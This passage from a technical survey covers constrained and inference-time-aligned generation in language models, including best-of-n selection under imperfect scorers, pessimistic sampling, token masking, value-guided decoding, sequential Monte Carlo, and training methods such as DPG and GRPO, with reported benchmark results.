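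Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the fall in accuracy using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, and the OASST scorer. On GSM8K, which contains elementary school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at n = 512. On the reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%.

In experiments on GSM8K with three base models, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues found that the selected answer's score kept rising with n after accuracy had begun to fall (*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, 2026), so the scores alone can't be used to detect when n is too large. They developed a way to choose n from logged data, using one answer with a known outcome for each prompt and a pool of extra samples from the model. Their cautious rule computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement at each candidate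 n and picks the n with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, it keeps n = 1.

Yu and colleagues instead correct the score. They train a small network to predict the scorer's internal features on typical answers. Its error is large on unusual answers, so subtracting that error from the score penalizes answers unlike those on which the scorer is reliable. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K was still 81.1% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, which was not in the network's training data, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Selecting by the penalty alone gave 22.1% there at n = 512, so including the score made selection worse.

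### A pessimistic alternative

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with a bound. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error on the base model's answers, with scores between 0 and 1. Let C measure how poorly the base model covers good answers. C is the average, over answers from an ideal model, of the ideal model's probability divided by the base model's. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected quality of best-of-n falls short of the ideal model's by at most

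C/n + √(n ε²)

The C/n term shrinks because more draws make it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates. The other term grows because more draws also produce more answers that the scorer overrates. The best n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a shortfall of about (Cε²)^(1/3). The unavoidable shortfall for any method is about √(Cε²). With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the best n is about 140 and best-of-n falls short by about 0.12, compared with an unavoidable 0.04.

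Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the lower figure in theory. It gives each answer a weight that rises in a straight line with its score:

w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − c)/β)

The operator chooses β, and the program sets c so that the weights of the n answers average 1. The program goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first accepted. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and β is 0.2, then c is 0.33 and the target probabilities are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. Best-of-4 would always return the answer that scored 0.8. Because β limits how large a weight can become, drawing more answers does not keep shifting the choice toward the highest scores.

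Huang and colleagues tested the method by generating 20,000 answers per prompt and repeatedly drawing subsamples from them. The prompts came from GSM8K, the math and chemistry parts of the multiple-choice test MMLU, and the harder math problems of MATH. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, for best-of-n at n = 8,192 and for the pessimistic method at its best β.

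| Scorer (parameters) | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: pessimistic | MMLU: best-of-n | MMLU: pessimistic | MATH: best-of-n | MATH: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

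Pessimism prevented the damage from the weakest scorer on GSM8K, and that is the only difference in the table that clearly exceeds the margins of error. The comparison also favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but fixed n at a very high value. They explain the near ties with their theory, which predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal when every answer is either right or wrong. A hard constraint judged by an imperfect scorer is such a case, so an operator enforcing one has little to gain from the more complicated method if there is enough data to tune n.

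A year later, one of the same researchers argued that the case against best-of-n was overstated more generally. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) observe that well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed the pessimistic method in practice, in either accuracy or the number of samples needed. They measure success by how often a judge prefers the selected answer to one from the base model, because scorers usually learn from such comparisons. They prove that, by this measure, tuned best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor and the pessimistic method can be arbitrarily worse than a simpler one.

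The simpler method draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M by score. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks from the best 100. This approximates the target distribution g for the test "the score is in the base model's top tenth", so it turns a graded rule into a hard one with an acceptance rate of 1/M. No answer becomes much more than M times as likely, however large N is. In the earlier example of a flaw that affects one answer in 1,000, flawed answers would stay at about 1% of returned answers. The operator still has to choose M, which requires some evidence about how often the scorer is wrong.

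The right amount of caution may differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates from each prompt's candidates how many answers score near the maximum. It selects almost as greedily as best-of-n when few do, and more conservatively when many do. It improved on fixed strategies across a range of models and scorers.

### Fewer and cheaper draws

For some constraints, an operator can reject fewer outputs and still sample exactly from g. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that records every opening that cannot lead to a permitted output and removes its probability from later draws. In the paper's example, the rule permits sums such as 1+0+1, but the model writes 0++. An older adaptive method rules out only texts that begin with 0++, which removes 9% of the total probability. The new method also rules out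 every invalid token the model could have chosen along the way, such as a plus sign at the start, and removes 63%.

Parys and colleagues also generated test files for software, where the older method sometimes still rejected over 99% of samples after drawing 1,000. The new method lowered the rejection rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples. It requires the model's next-token probabilities and a rule that a program can check on unfinished text. Its benefit builds up over many outputs from the same prompt, so it helps little in a chatbot that receives a new prompt each time.

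Another way to save compute is to use less of it for each draw. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis use a small model to draft candidates for a larger one. Their method approximates soft best-of-n, which favors high-scoring candidates without always choosing the highest. On math and science benchmarks, the method was more accurate than soft best-of-n with the small model alone, and in some settings it was also more accurate than soft best-of-n with the large model.

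*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer draws because it rejects outputs before they are finished. A value model, trained in advance, predicts how well an output will score once it is complete. An exact sampler could accept each generation step with probability exp(v − B), where v is the predicted value and B is an upper limit on v for all outputs. But v is far below B for most steps, so this sampler rejects nearly all of them. The method replaces B with a learned baseline that depends on the output so far, which raises the acceptance rate. Occasionally v exceeds the baseline, and the sampled distribution then departs slightly from the target.

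The reported reductions in queries, 12.5 times fewer than rejection sampling and 7 times fewer than best-of-n, come from a toy problem with no language in it. The model generated points on a plane from two widely separated bell curves, and the rewarded region contained about 0.1% of the probability. The learned baselines used as much computation as 5.5 ordinary draws, compared with 69 for rejection sampling. The rejection sampler also worked step by step with the same value model, unlike the plain loop, which tests finished answers.

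The method used only 20% to 40% less computation than best-of-n on LLaDA-8B, a language model that starts from masked text and fills it in over several passes. The test's only prompt asked for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C. One unguided answer scored 0.77 on average, and the better of two scored 0.89. Learned baselines reached 0.92 with the computation of 1.6 draws, while stepwise rejection needed 12.6. In another test, the method outperformed best-of-n at equal computation on 102 new prompts, but these all followed the training prompts' template.

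Madhow and colleagues' theory covers models that generate text from left to right, but they did not test one. Their draw counts also exclude the compute used to train the value model, which had about 82 million parameters in the test with new prompts. The method is itself a form of amortization, because the operator trains a small model once to reduce the number of attempts required from a much larger one.

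## Steering generation token by token

An operator who can read the model's next-token probabilities can enforce a rule while the model is generating its answer. The simplest way is masking, which removes the forbidden tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Because masking is based only on the next token, the resulting distribution of answers can be far from the target distribution g.

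### What masking distorts

Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is A or B, with probability 0.5 each. The second is a forbidden word with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B.

| Output | Base model | Target g | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then a permitted word | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B, then a permitted word | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A or B, then the forbidden word | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

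Neither A nor B breaks the rule, so masking leaves the first choice at 50% each. At the second token, it deletes the forbidden word and gives all of that word's probability to the permitted ones. Texts that begin with A therefore become five times as likely as under g. The divergence of the masked model from g is

0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) = 0.37 nats

None of this comes from violations, so adding a rejection loop would not reduce it.

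In longer texts, masking can lead the model into dead ends. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* gives the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no sensible way to continue. Parys and colleagues note that a masked model may also never finish, for instance if it keeps opening brackets without closing them.

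### Weighting tokens by how the text can end

Dai and Du's formula implies that the software can correct the distortion by multiplying each token's probability by the share of the base model's continuations from that token that would pass. This share is the value of the partial text. In the example, the value is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. Multiplying these by the tokens' base probabilities of 0.5 gives 0.05 and 0.45, which rescale to 10% and 90%, as in g. For a graded score, the value is the average of exp(r/λ) over the continuations.

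True values would also save a lot of computation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability under a rule that bans c. A text of 50 letters passes with probability (2/3)^50, so generating whole texts until one passes would take about 640 million attempts on average. Choosing each letter by its value takes an average of 1.5 tries per letter, or 75 for the whole text. Masking would also be exact here, because every permitted letter leaves the same chance of finishing without a c.

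However, computing a value exactly means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Kim and colleagues' theorem implies that for some constraints, no efficient model can do this if P ≠ NP, so in practice the software uses estimates.

### Where the values come from

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a predictor to judge from a partial text whether the finished text would have a given attribute, such as formality, and used its output to adjust the base model's next-token probabilities. They used this method to complete couplets, control topics and make translations more formal. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes a similar network, called a prefix scorer, that learns to predict a finished text's score from partial texts by minimizing squared error. The paper also shows that a FUDGE predictor can solve the KL-penalized reinforcement learning problem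 if its training texts come from the base model.

This kind of guidance is itself partly amortized, so the predictor has its own amortization gap and makes further errors on unfamiliar prompts. But the base model's weights stay the same, and adding a rule requires only a new predictor.

Training a usable predictor can be difficult. In one experiment from *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), a value function trained on 10,000 prompts, each with ten scored answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave no meaningful estimate of the final score. Changing the learning rate and the architecture did not fix this, although the same architecture had worked on answers from Qwen3-8B.

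Guidance also adds computation at every step because each candidate token produces a different partial text that must be scored. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reduces this computation by scoring only the few tokens that the base model rates most likely. Tokens outside that group cannot be selected, even if they would have led to good text.

An operator can avoid training a predictor by sampling continuations during generation, which moves all the computation for steering to run time. *ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this at a limited number of points in each text. At each point, it proposes several continuations and completes each one several times. It then chooses a continuation at random, with probability proportional to the average of exp(r/λ) over its completions. A small model can write the completions, with a correction for the difference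 between its probabilities and the main model's. With one guidance point and λ close to zero, the method becomes best-of-n.

A preference-trained model can also supply the values. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) compares a model before and after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. At each step, the method discards tokens that have low probability under the trained model. From the rest, it picks the token whose probability training raised by the largest factor. This requires running both models for each token, which takes about as much computation as best-of-2. The method beat best-of-2 in 59% to 95% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset.

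Berdoz and colleagues also trained the model on the method's answers, which improved its ordinary answers without the second computation at run time. However, because the method always takes the highest ratio, it searches for high-scoring answers and does not preserve the proportions in g.

### How small errors compound

Small errors in the estimated values of partial texts can add up to a poor distribution over finished texts. In Rohatgi and colleagues' three-letter example, suppose the estimate is 10% too high whenever the text so far ends in "a" and correct otherwise. The software then chooses "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The resulting divergence is only 0.0011 nats per letter, but it reaches 1.1 nats over a text of 1,000 letters. The violation rate stays at zero because no text contains the forbidden "c".

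The estimates can also be late. If each one reflects the text as it stood a token earlier, it gives every candidate for the next token the same value and so provides no guidance. But a late estimate still shows whether the previous token was a mistake, so VGB, a method from Rohatgi and colleagues, either adds a token or removes the last one at each step. The weight for adding a token is its probability times the estimated value of the text it would create, and the weight for removing the last one is the estimated value of the current text.

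If an exact test scores the finished texts, the output of this random walk converges to g even when the intermediate estimates are wrong by a constant factor. However, the number of steps this guarantee requires grows at least with the square of the text's length.

Even without a trained predictor, the walk can improve on masking. Rohatgi and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-0.5B generate 32-token sentences without the letter e. They used a crude value that was zero for any text containing an e and otherwise depended only on the text's length. GPT-4o-mini, a larger model, rated the walk's sentences more coherent than those produced by masking.

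Another remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, extends many partial texts in parallel. After each token, the software weights each text by its new estimated value divided by its old one. It then draws a new set from them in proportion to these weights, which tends to copy promising texts and drop poor ones. The ratios multiply along each text, so the intermediate estimates cancel and only the final score remains. With enough texts, errors in the estimates waste computation but do not change the result.

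### What theory says about imperfect values

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the error of sequential Monte Carlo with N parallel texts of H tokens:

error ≤ √(H² C (D + 1) / N)

The error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. C is the largest factor by which the target raises a token's probability at any step. D measures how far the estimated values distort the distributions of partial texts, using the chi-squared divergence.

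For H = 100, C = 2 and D = 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 would take four million parallel texts. The experiments described here use a few dozen at most, so the bound is more useful for showing what affects the error than for choosing N. A better estimator reduces D. A model that already fits the constraint has a lower C, because the target changes its token probabilities less.

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) measure the estimator's quality by its Bellman error, the mismatch between the value it assigns to a partial text and the average value it assigns one step later. For a text of T steps, they prove that an error of about 1/T reduces the computation needed for sampling from exponential in T to polynomial. They also prove that a single guided pass without correction cannot become arbitrarily accurate unless the values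 are perfect. Their condition is consistent with Rohatgi and colleagues' result, because a relative error of 1/T at each of T steps compounds to a factor of at most about 2.7.

This theory may predict sampling error better than it predicts useful answers. In Golowich, Chen and colleagues' tests on the math problems of Math500, sequential Monte Carlo with 32 texts was more accurate than best-of-32 on most problems. In controlled tests that varied the prompts or values, the quantities in their bound predicted the sampling error well. On the math problems, however, value estimates that were worse by the chi-squared measure often went with higher accuracy. An operator who cares only about correct answers therefore cannot choose a value function by how faithfully it reproduces the target.

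### Updating the weights for one request

With exact values, software can sample a text of n tokens using a number of value queries proportional to n. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026) proves that any general method needs nearly n² queries when the values are known only to within a constant factor, which settles a question researchers posed in 2010. The backtracking walk and sequential Monte Carlo therefore use close to the fewest queries possible, and sequential Monte Carlo can run many of its queries in parallel.

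Test-time training can get around the limit by updating the model's weights during inference. The system trains the model on its own partial answers and their scores, so that it moves closer to the target for that request. AlphaProof, the first AI system to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, used reinforcement learning in this way.

In Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi's formal version, the algorithm is given a list of candidate distributions that includes the target. A simplified form of the algorithm samples tokens from the average of all the candidates. When a text's estimated probability is much higher than its probability under the average, the algorithm discards the candidates that don't match the estimate. This removes at least half of them each time, so a list of a million needs at most about 20 rounds. The full algorithm reuses partial texts between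 rounds, and the number of queries grows roughly with n√(log F), where n is the length of the text in tokens and F is the number of candidates. If log F is about n, a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 30,000 queries instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The algorithm has to go through every candidate explicitly, which makes it impractical for lists of this size. Unlike amortization, it updates the weights for a single request, so the operator has to train again for the next one unless the updates carry over.

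### Checking only the tokens that matter

A program can often check whether a partial text has already broken a rule about JSON, database queries or chemical formulas. Masking then needs no learned value function, but it can be slow because vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens and the software has to check all of them at every step. The software can prepare many of these checks in advance if a grammar describes the rule, but not if the rule is defined by an arbitrary test program.

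Adaptive weighted rejection sampling avoids most of the token checks that full masking requires. The software draws a token from the model's probabilities and tests it. If the token fails, the software removes it from the vocabulary for that step, rescales the remaining probabilities, and draws again. The first token that passes has exactly the same distribution as under masking. On a benchmark of text patterns, the method took 0.13 seconds per example, compared with 6.91 seconds for full masking, with no loss of accuracy.

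Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the distortion. It generates several texts in parallel and weights each one by Z, the total probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at the current step. If a text's Z is low, its earlier tokens were probably a poor choice. In the two-token example, texts that begin with A get a weight of 0.1 at the second step, and texts that begin with B get 0.9. Resampling by these weights restores the proportions in g if there are enough parallel texts.

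Without checking every token, the software cannot compute Z, but it can estimate it. After finding a permitted token, it continues drawing until it finds another permitted one, which may be the same token again. The estimate is

Ẑ = (1 − ψ)/(n + 1)

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens that failed before the first success, and n is the number of failures in both rounds. For example, if one permitted and one forbidden token each have probability 0.5, the estimate is 1 a quarter of the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 0.25 half of the time. It averages exactly 0.5, and an estimate with the right average is enough for sequential Monte Carlo.

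The table gives results from *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* for versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy, except for molecules, where they measure resemblance to known drugs. Seconds per example are in parentheses.

| Task | No constraint | Adaptive rejection, one text | Ten whole outputs, failures discarded | Adaptive rejection with weights, five texts |
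|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (SQL) | 0.53 (0.8) | 0.57 (1.1) | 0.60 (2.8) | 0.61 (5.3) |
| JSON | 0.68 (2.4) | 0.78 (3.8) | 0.85 (6.2) | 0.90 (10.5) |
| Inferring an agent's goal | 0.03 (1.1) | 0.18 (0.8) | 0.21 (4.6) | 0.53 (2.6) |
| Molecules | 0.15 (0.5) | 0.57 (0.6) | 0.54 (2.0) | 0.57 (1.5) |
| Text patterns | 0.57 (0.1) | 0.99 (0.1) | 0.78 (0.3) | 0.99 (0.4) |

The weights helped most with inferring goals, where accuracy almost tripled. They did not help with molecules or text patterns, where the test programs allow a token only if the output can still end in a permitted way. For database queries, generating ten outputs and discarding the failures was about as accurate and took half the time.

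The amount of computation guidance needs depends heavily on how well the model already follows the rule. The average number of failed checks before the first success is the sum of p/(p + Z) over the forbidden tokens, where p is each token's probability and Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens. A single forbidden token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.9 failed checks, compared with nine for a loop that can draw the same token again. If permitted tokens have 99% of the probability, the average is at most about 0.01. Thousands of very unlikely forbidden tokens add almost no failed checks, whereas full masking would check them all.

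In the text-pattern experiments, the software typically checked only two or three tokens per step. It checked more when the masked and unmasked probabilities diverged more, as measured by −log Z, so more accurate models needed fewer checks. Training a model on the constraint should similarly reduce the number of checks, which would make training useful even to an operator who plans to keep the run-time check.

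### Remembering dead ends

Parys and colleagues use constrained adaptive rejection sampling to keep known dead ends out of later draws. The method combines guidance during generation with a final test of the whole output. The software builds a tree of the prefixes it has seen and stores, for each one, an upper bound on the chance that the base model will finish without reaching a known dead end. Every bound starts at 1. The software multiplies each next-token probability by the bound for the resulting prefix, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

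After each draw, whether it passes or fails, the software sets the bounds for the forbidden tokens along the way to zero and lowers the bounds for all the openings that lead to them. In the two-token example, if the first draw begins with A, the bound for A falls from 1 to 0.1, and the software chooses A about 9% of the time on the next draw. The bound for B is still too high because the software has not yet found the dead end there, but the final test rejects outputs that reach it, so the accepted texts are in the right proportions from the start. Once the software has explored B as well, it no longer needs to reject anything.

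The bounds thus serve as a value function that the software builds as it runs, without training or approximation error. Parys and colleagues prove that the acceptance rate never falls as the tree grows. They also show that each draw removes less wasted probability on average than earlier ones, so an operator can stop updating the tree once the gains become small.

On Spider, a benchmark of questions to translate into SQL, exact sampling with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right query 57.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for masking. It needed 1.11 draws per query, while plain rejection sampling needed 2.06 and was about as accurate. The better answers therefore come from removing the distortion rather than from the tree, which reduces the number of draws needed. The weighted method gained a similar amount over its own masked baseline on this benchmark.

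For molecules, the method took 183 draws to get 100 permitted outputs, compared with 793 for plain rejection. For XML files used in software testing, it took 440 draws to get 100 files, while plain rejection failed to produce that many in 2,000. The method's files also made the tested program run about 12% more lines of its code than files generated with masking did.

Parys and colleagues find that the savings are greatest when fewer than half of the base model's outputs pass and the grammar permits only a few tokens at each step. The method saves less on SQL, where the model already follows the rule fairly well, but each query also takes less computation to begin with. The method works poorly when violations are scattered among many unlikely openings. If a rule requires a certain word at the 20th token, each failed draw reveals only one of a vast number of ways to reach that point without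 it.

### Structured output

OpenAI combined training and masking to make its models follow JSON schemas, which specify the fields an output must contain and the type of data in each. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained to understand complicated schemas matched the schema on 93% of OpenAI's benchmark, and that adding masking raised this to 100%. GPT-4-0613, an older model without masking, scored less than 40%.

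When the software first receives a schema, it converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe structures nested to any depth. Preparing the grammar usually takes less than ten seconds but can take up to a minute. The software then stores the result, so later requests with the same schema run with almost no extra delay. Each new schema requires this preparation once, but the operator doesn't have to retrain the model.

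The training probably also makes masking less disruptive, because a model that usually follows the schema needs fewer forced tokens. If 93% of a model's outputs match the schema, g is 0.07 nats from that model. If 40% match, the distance is 0.92 nats.

Even with masking, an output can fail to match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit before finishing. The software marks refusals in a separate field so a developer's program can detect them. Masking also cannot ensure that the values are right, so a valid JSON object may contain a wrong total or a mistaken step in a calculation.

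The check behind the more recent JSON results in the table above was less complete. The test program could detect only some schema violations before the end of a document, so steering a single text reached just 78%. Weighting five parallel texts raised this to 90% but took 4.4 times as long as unconstrained generation. The code was unoptimized Python, so a production system would probably be faster.

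As with SQL, masking can make JSON outputs less useful even when they are all valid. In Parys and colleagues' software tests, JSON files sampled exactly from g covered about 12% more of the program's code than files generated with masking.

If the schema contains only an answer field, a model that has not reasoned beforehand must answer immediately. OpenAI suggests adding a separate field for reasoning, and its example places that field before the final answer.

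## Training the constraint into the weights

A developer can train a model to imitate the outputs produced with rejection, best-of-n sampling or a prompt. The choice of procedure largely determines what data the developer needs and how the trained model is likely to fail.

### Fine-tuning on outputs that passed

In the simplest method, the developer runs the rejection loop, sampling answers from the base model and discarding those that fail the test, then trains the model to predict the remaining answers token by token. This minimizes the forward divergence, KL(g‖a′). Dai and Du give STaR and RFT, two methods for teaching models to reason, as examples.

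The method needs only prompts, the base model and the test, so nobody has to write example answers. But if only 0.23% of outputs pass, a developer has to sample about 435,000 outputs to get 1,000 accepted examples. The developer can balance the dataset by sampling until every prompt has, say, ten accepted answers, but then nearly all the computation goes to the hardest prompts.

Collecting the next batch from the partly trained model changes the target. This model passes more often, so it needs fewer draws, but filtering the outputs of a model a′ yields g′ instead of g. The second round therefore trains on any distortion from the first. Suppose training has left the bank's chatbot giving its first permitted reply nine times as often as its second. Filtering its replies preserves that nine-to-one ratio, although g requires five to three.

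### Weighting the model's own attempts

Distributional policy gradient (DPG), the training method behind the distributional approach of 2020, also samples from the model while it trains. It keeps the target at g by giving each sampled output y a weight:

g(y)/a′(y) − 1

Training raises the log-probability of outputs with positive weights and lowers it for outputs with negative weights, in proportion to the weight. Averaged over many samples, these updates reduce KL(g‖a′). *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) writes the same gradient as a sum over tokens, which has the form of ordinary next-token training on texts drawn from the target. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that if the samples come from the base model instead, DPG reduces to filtered fine-tuning.

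The table shows the weights for a version of the bank's chatbot partway through training. The last column gives the weights that reinforcement learning would use, which are the score (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) minus the model's average score of 0.8.

| Reply | Base model | Target g | Model in training | DPG weight | Reinforcement learning weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First permitted reply | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.7 | −0.11 | 0.2 |
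| Second permitted reply | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.1 | 2.75 | 0.2 |
| Replies with investment advice | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.8 |

DPG makes the first permitted reply slightly less likely because the model already gives it too often. It makes the second reply much more likely.

To compute the weights, the developer needs the base model's probability for every sampled output and an estimate of Z for every prompt. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate Z from the outputs they already sample for training, so the estimate requires no extra generation.

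DPG can become unstable when the model gives an output much less probability than g does. If the model's probability is a thousandth of g's, the weight is 999, and a single such sample can dominate an update. Kruszewski and colleagues cap the weights at 10 for this reason. DPG also starts slowly when Z is small, because nearly all the early samples fail the constraint and provide little information about what the model should write instead.

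### A required word and a happy ending

Kim and colleagues compared filtered fine-tuning, prompting and DPG on two constraints that the base model almost never satisfies. In their framework, GUARD, each method approximates g, and a rejection loop discards samples that violate the constraint. Every output therefore satisfies the constraint, but the methods differ in how many samples the loop draws per output and how closely the distribution of outputs matches g.

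In the first experiment, Gemma-2B was given no prompt and had to write 30 tokens that included the word "amazing". It succeeded in 0.23% of attempts, or once in 435. With 800,000 samples drawn during training, the best method raised the acceptance rate to 41.6%, so sampling until an output passed took an average of 2.4 draws.

The second experiment used a GPT-2 model already fine-tuned on short everyday stories. The model was given two gloomy opening sentences and had to complete the story with a last sentence that a sentiment classifier scored above 0.98 for positivity. The acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

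Filtered fine-tuning improved at first in both experiments and then stalled, while DPG continued to improve. Fine-tuning stalled partly because it had little data. In the first experiment, 800,000 draws from the base model would yield only about 1,800 accepted texts. DPG draws from the model in training, so its supply of accepted texts grew as the model improved. Kim and colleagues also attribute the plateau to the growing mismatch between the model in training and the base model that supplied its data.

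The weight formula suggests another reason. As a′ approaches g, the DPG weights shrink toward zero and the updates become less noisy, whereas fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of each accepted text at full strength, however close the model already is to g.

Prompting required no training, but it raised the acceptance rate less for GPT-2 than for the larger Gemma-2B. Kim and colleagues measured the loss of variety with Self-BLEU, which is higher when texts in a set share more short sequences of words. They also measured how similar the texts were in meaning. The table includes only texts that passed the test, and lower figures indicate more variety.

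| Measure | Word: target g | Word: DPG | Word: prompting | Ending: target g | Ending: DPG | Ending: prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, sequences of 2 | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.438 | 0.744 | 0.753 | 0.827 |
| Self-BLEU, sequences of 3 | 0.117 | 0.124 | 0.260 | 0.569 | 0.578 | 0.701 |
| Self-BLEU, sequences of 4 | 0.057 | 0.067 | 0.193 | 0.458 | 0.469 | 0.621 |
| Self-BLEU, sequences of 5 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.156 | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.554 |
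| Similarity in meaning | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.488 | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.956 |

DPG stayed close to g on every measure. Prompting also changed where the constraint took effect. In prompted texts, "amazing" usually appeared near the beginning, while under g it was spread fairly evenly. Prompted stories became positive abruptly and too early, although the rule applied only to the last sentence.

The most efficient approach was to start DPG with samples from the prompted model. This provided plenty of passing texts from the beginning, and the DPG weights could then correct the prompt's distortions. In the first experiment, this "warm start" had a higher acceptance rate and stayed closer to g than every version of filtered fine-tuning, for the same number of samples.

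As Dai and Du describe, the operator can correct the distortion that remains after the rejection loop by drawing several candidates from the trained model and weighting each by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the trained model. Kim and colleagues tried a related method, Metropolis–Hastings sampling, whose output eventually converges to g. Convergence was very slow, and each step required at least as much computation as a full run of the rejection loop.

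The experiments used models that were small even at the time, Gemma-2B from 2024 and GPT-2 from 2019, and both wrote only short texts. A current model would probably include a required word nearly every time the prompt asked for it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the training methods compare when few outputs pass than of the acceptance rates a developer should expect today.

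### Reinforcement learning against the test

Reinforcement learning also samples from the model during training, but bases each update on the score alone. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that with a pass-or-fail score and no KL penalty, the gradient does not account for how the model divides its probability among passing answers.

In the bank example, both permitted replies have a weight of 0.2, but the model gives the first one seven times as often. The first reply's total boost is therefore seven times as large, and its lead over the second grows. The KL penalty counteracts this, but Kruszewski and colleagues note that some developers set it to zero.

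A popular algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt. As Dai and Du describe it, GRPO then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The developer needs prompts and a scorer but no example answers. However, if every answer in a group fails, the scores are all equal and the group provides no information. When 1% of answers are accepted, this happens in 92% of groups of eight, so starting from a prompted or filtered model helps here too.

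Kruszewski and colleagues measured the loss of variety using DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters that writes proofs in Lean. They trained it on about 10,000 problems with several algorithms, sampling 512 proofs at each of 200 steps, and tested it on 200 new problems. The model trained using GRPO without a penalty solved far more problems on the first attempt than the original model. But by 16 attempts per problem, the original model had caught up and begun to overtake it. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times.

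Their method generalizes DPG by adding a setting, α, that shifts the objective from the forward divergence at 0 to the reverse divergence at 1. At α = 0.25, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than with any other method, and its first attempts were considerably better than the original model's. At α = 0.995 or higher, the model matched reinforcement learning on first attempts and usually solved more problems when given many attempts.

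GRPO and the version with α = 0.999 turned many medium and hard problems into easy ones, which the model solved at least 80% of the time. But within the same number of attempts, these trained models never solved some other problems that the original model had sometimes solved. At α = 0.25, fewer problems became easier, but only three went from sometimes solved to never solved.

*GFlowRL* (2026) uses a related strategy for graded scores. It trains the model to sample answers in proportion to the exponential of their scores, rather than to maximize the score, so the model keeps producing several kinds of good answers.

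Varied outputs help a theorem prover, which needs only one correct proof among 256 attempts, but variety matters much less for refusals to help with weapons. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their models with more varied outputs follow the test less strictly, which could be a problem when the test enforces a policy. They suggest keeping the test at run time, as GUARD does.

### Distilling best-of-n

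For a graded rule, a developer can run best-of-n on the training prompts and fine-tune the model on the answers it selects. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combines this with reinforcement learning on the rank of each answer.

Let u again be the share of the base model's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by about n u^(n−1), whose logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. The resulting distribution is also the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective if the score is log u and λ is 1/(n − 1). A developer can therefore train toward best-of-n with ordinary reinforcement learning by replacing raw scores with log u.

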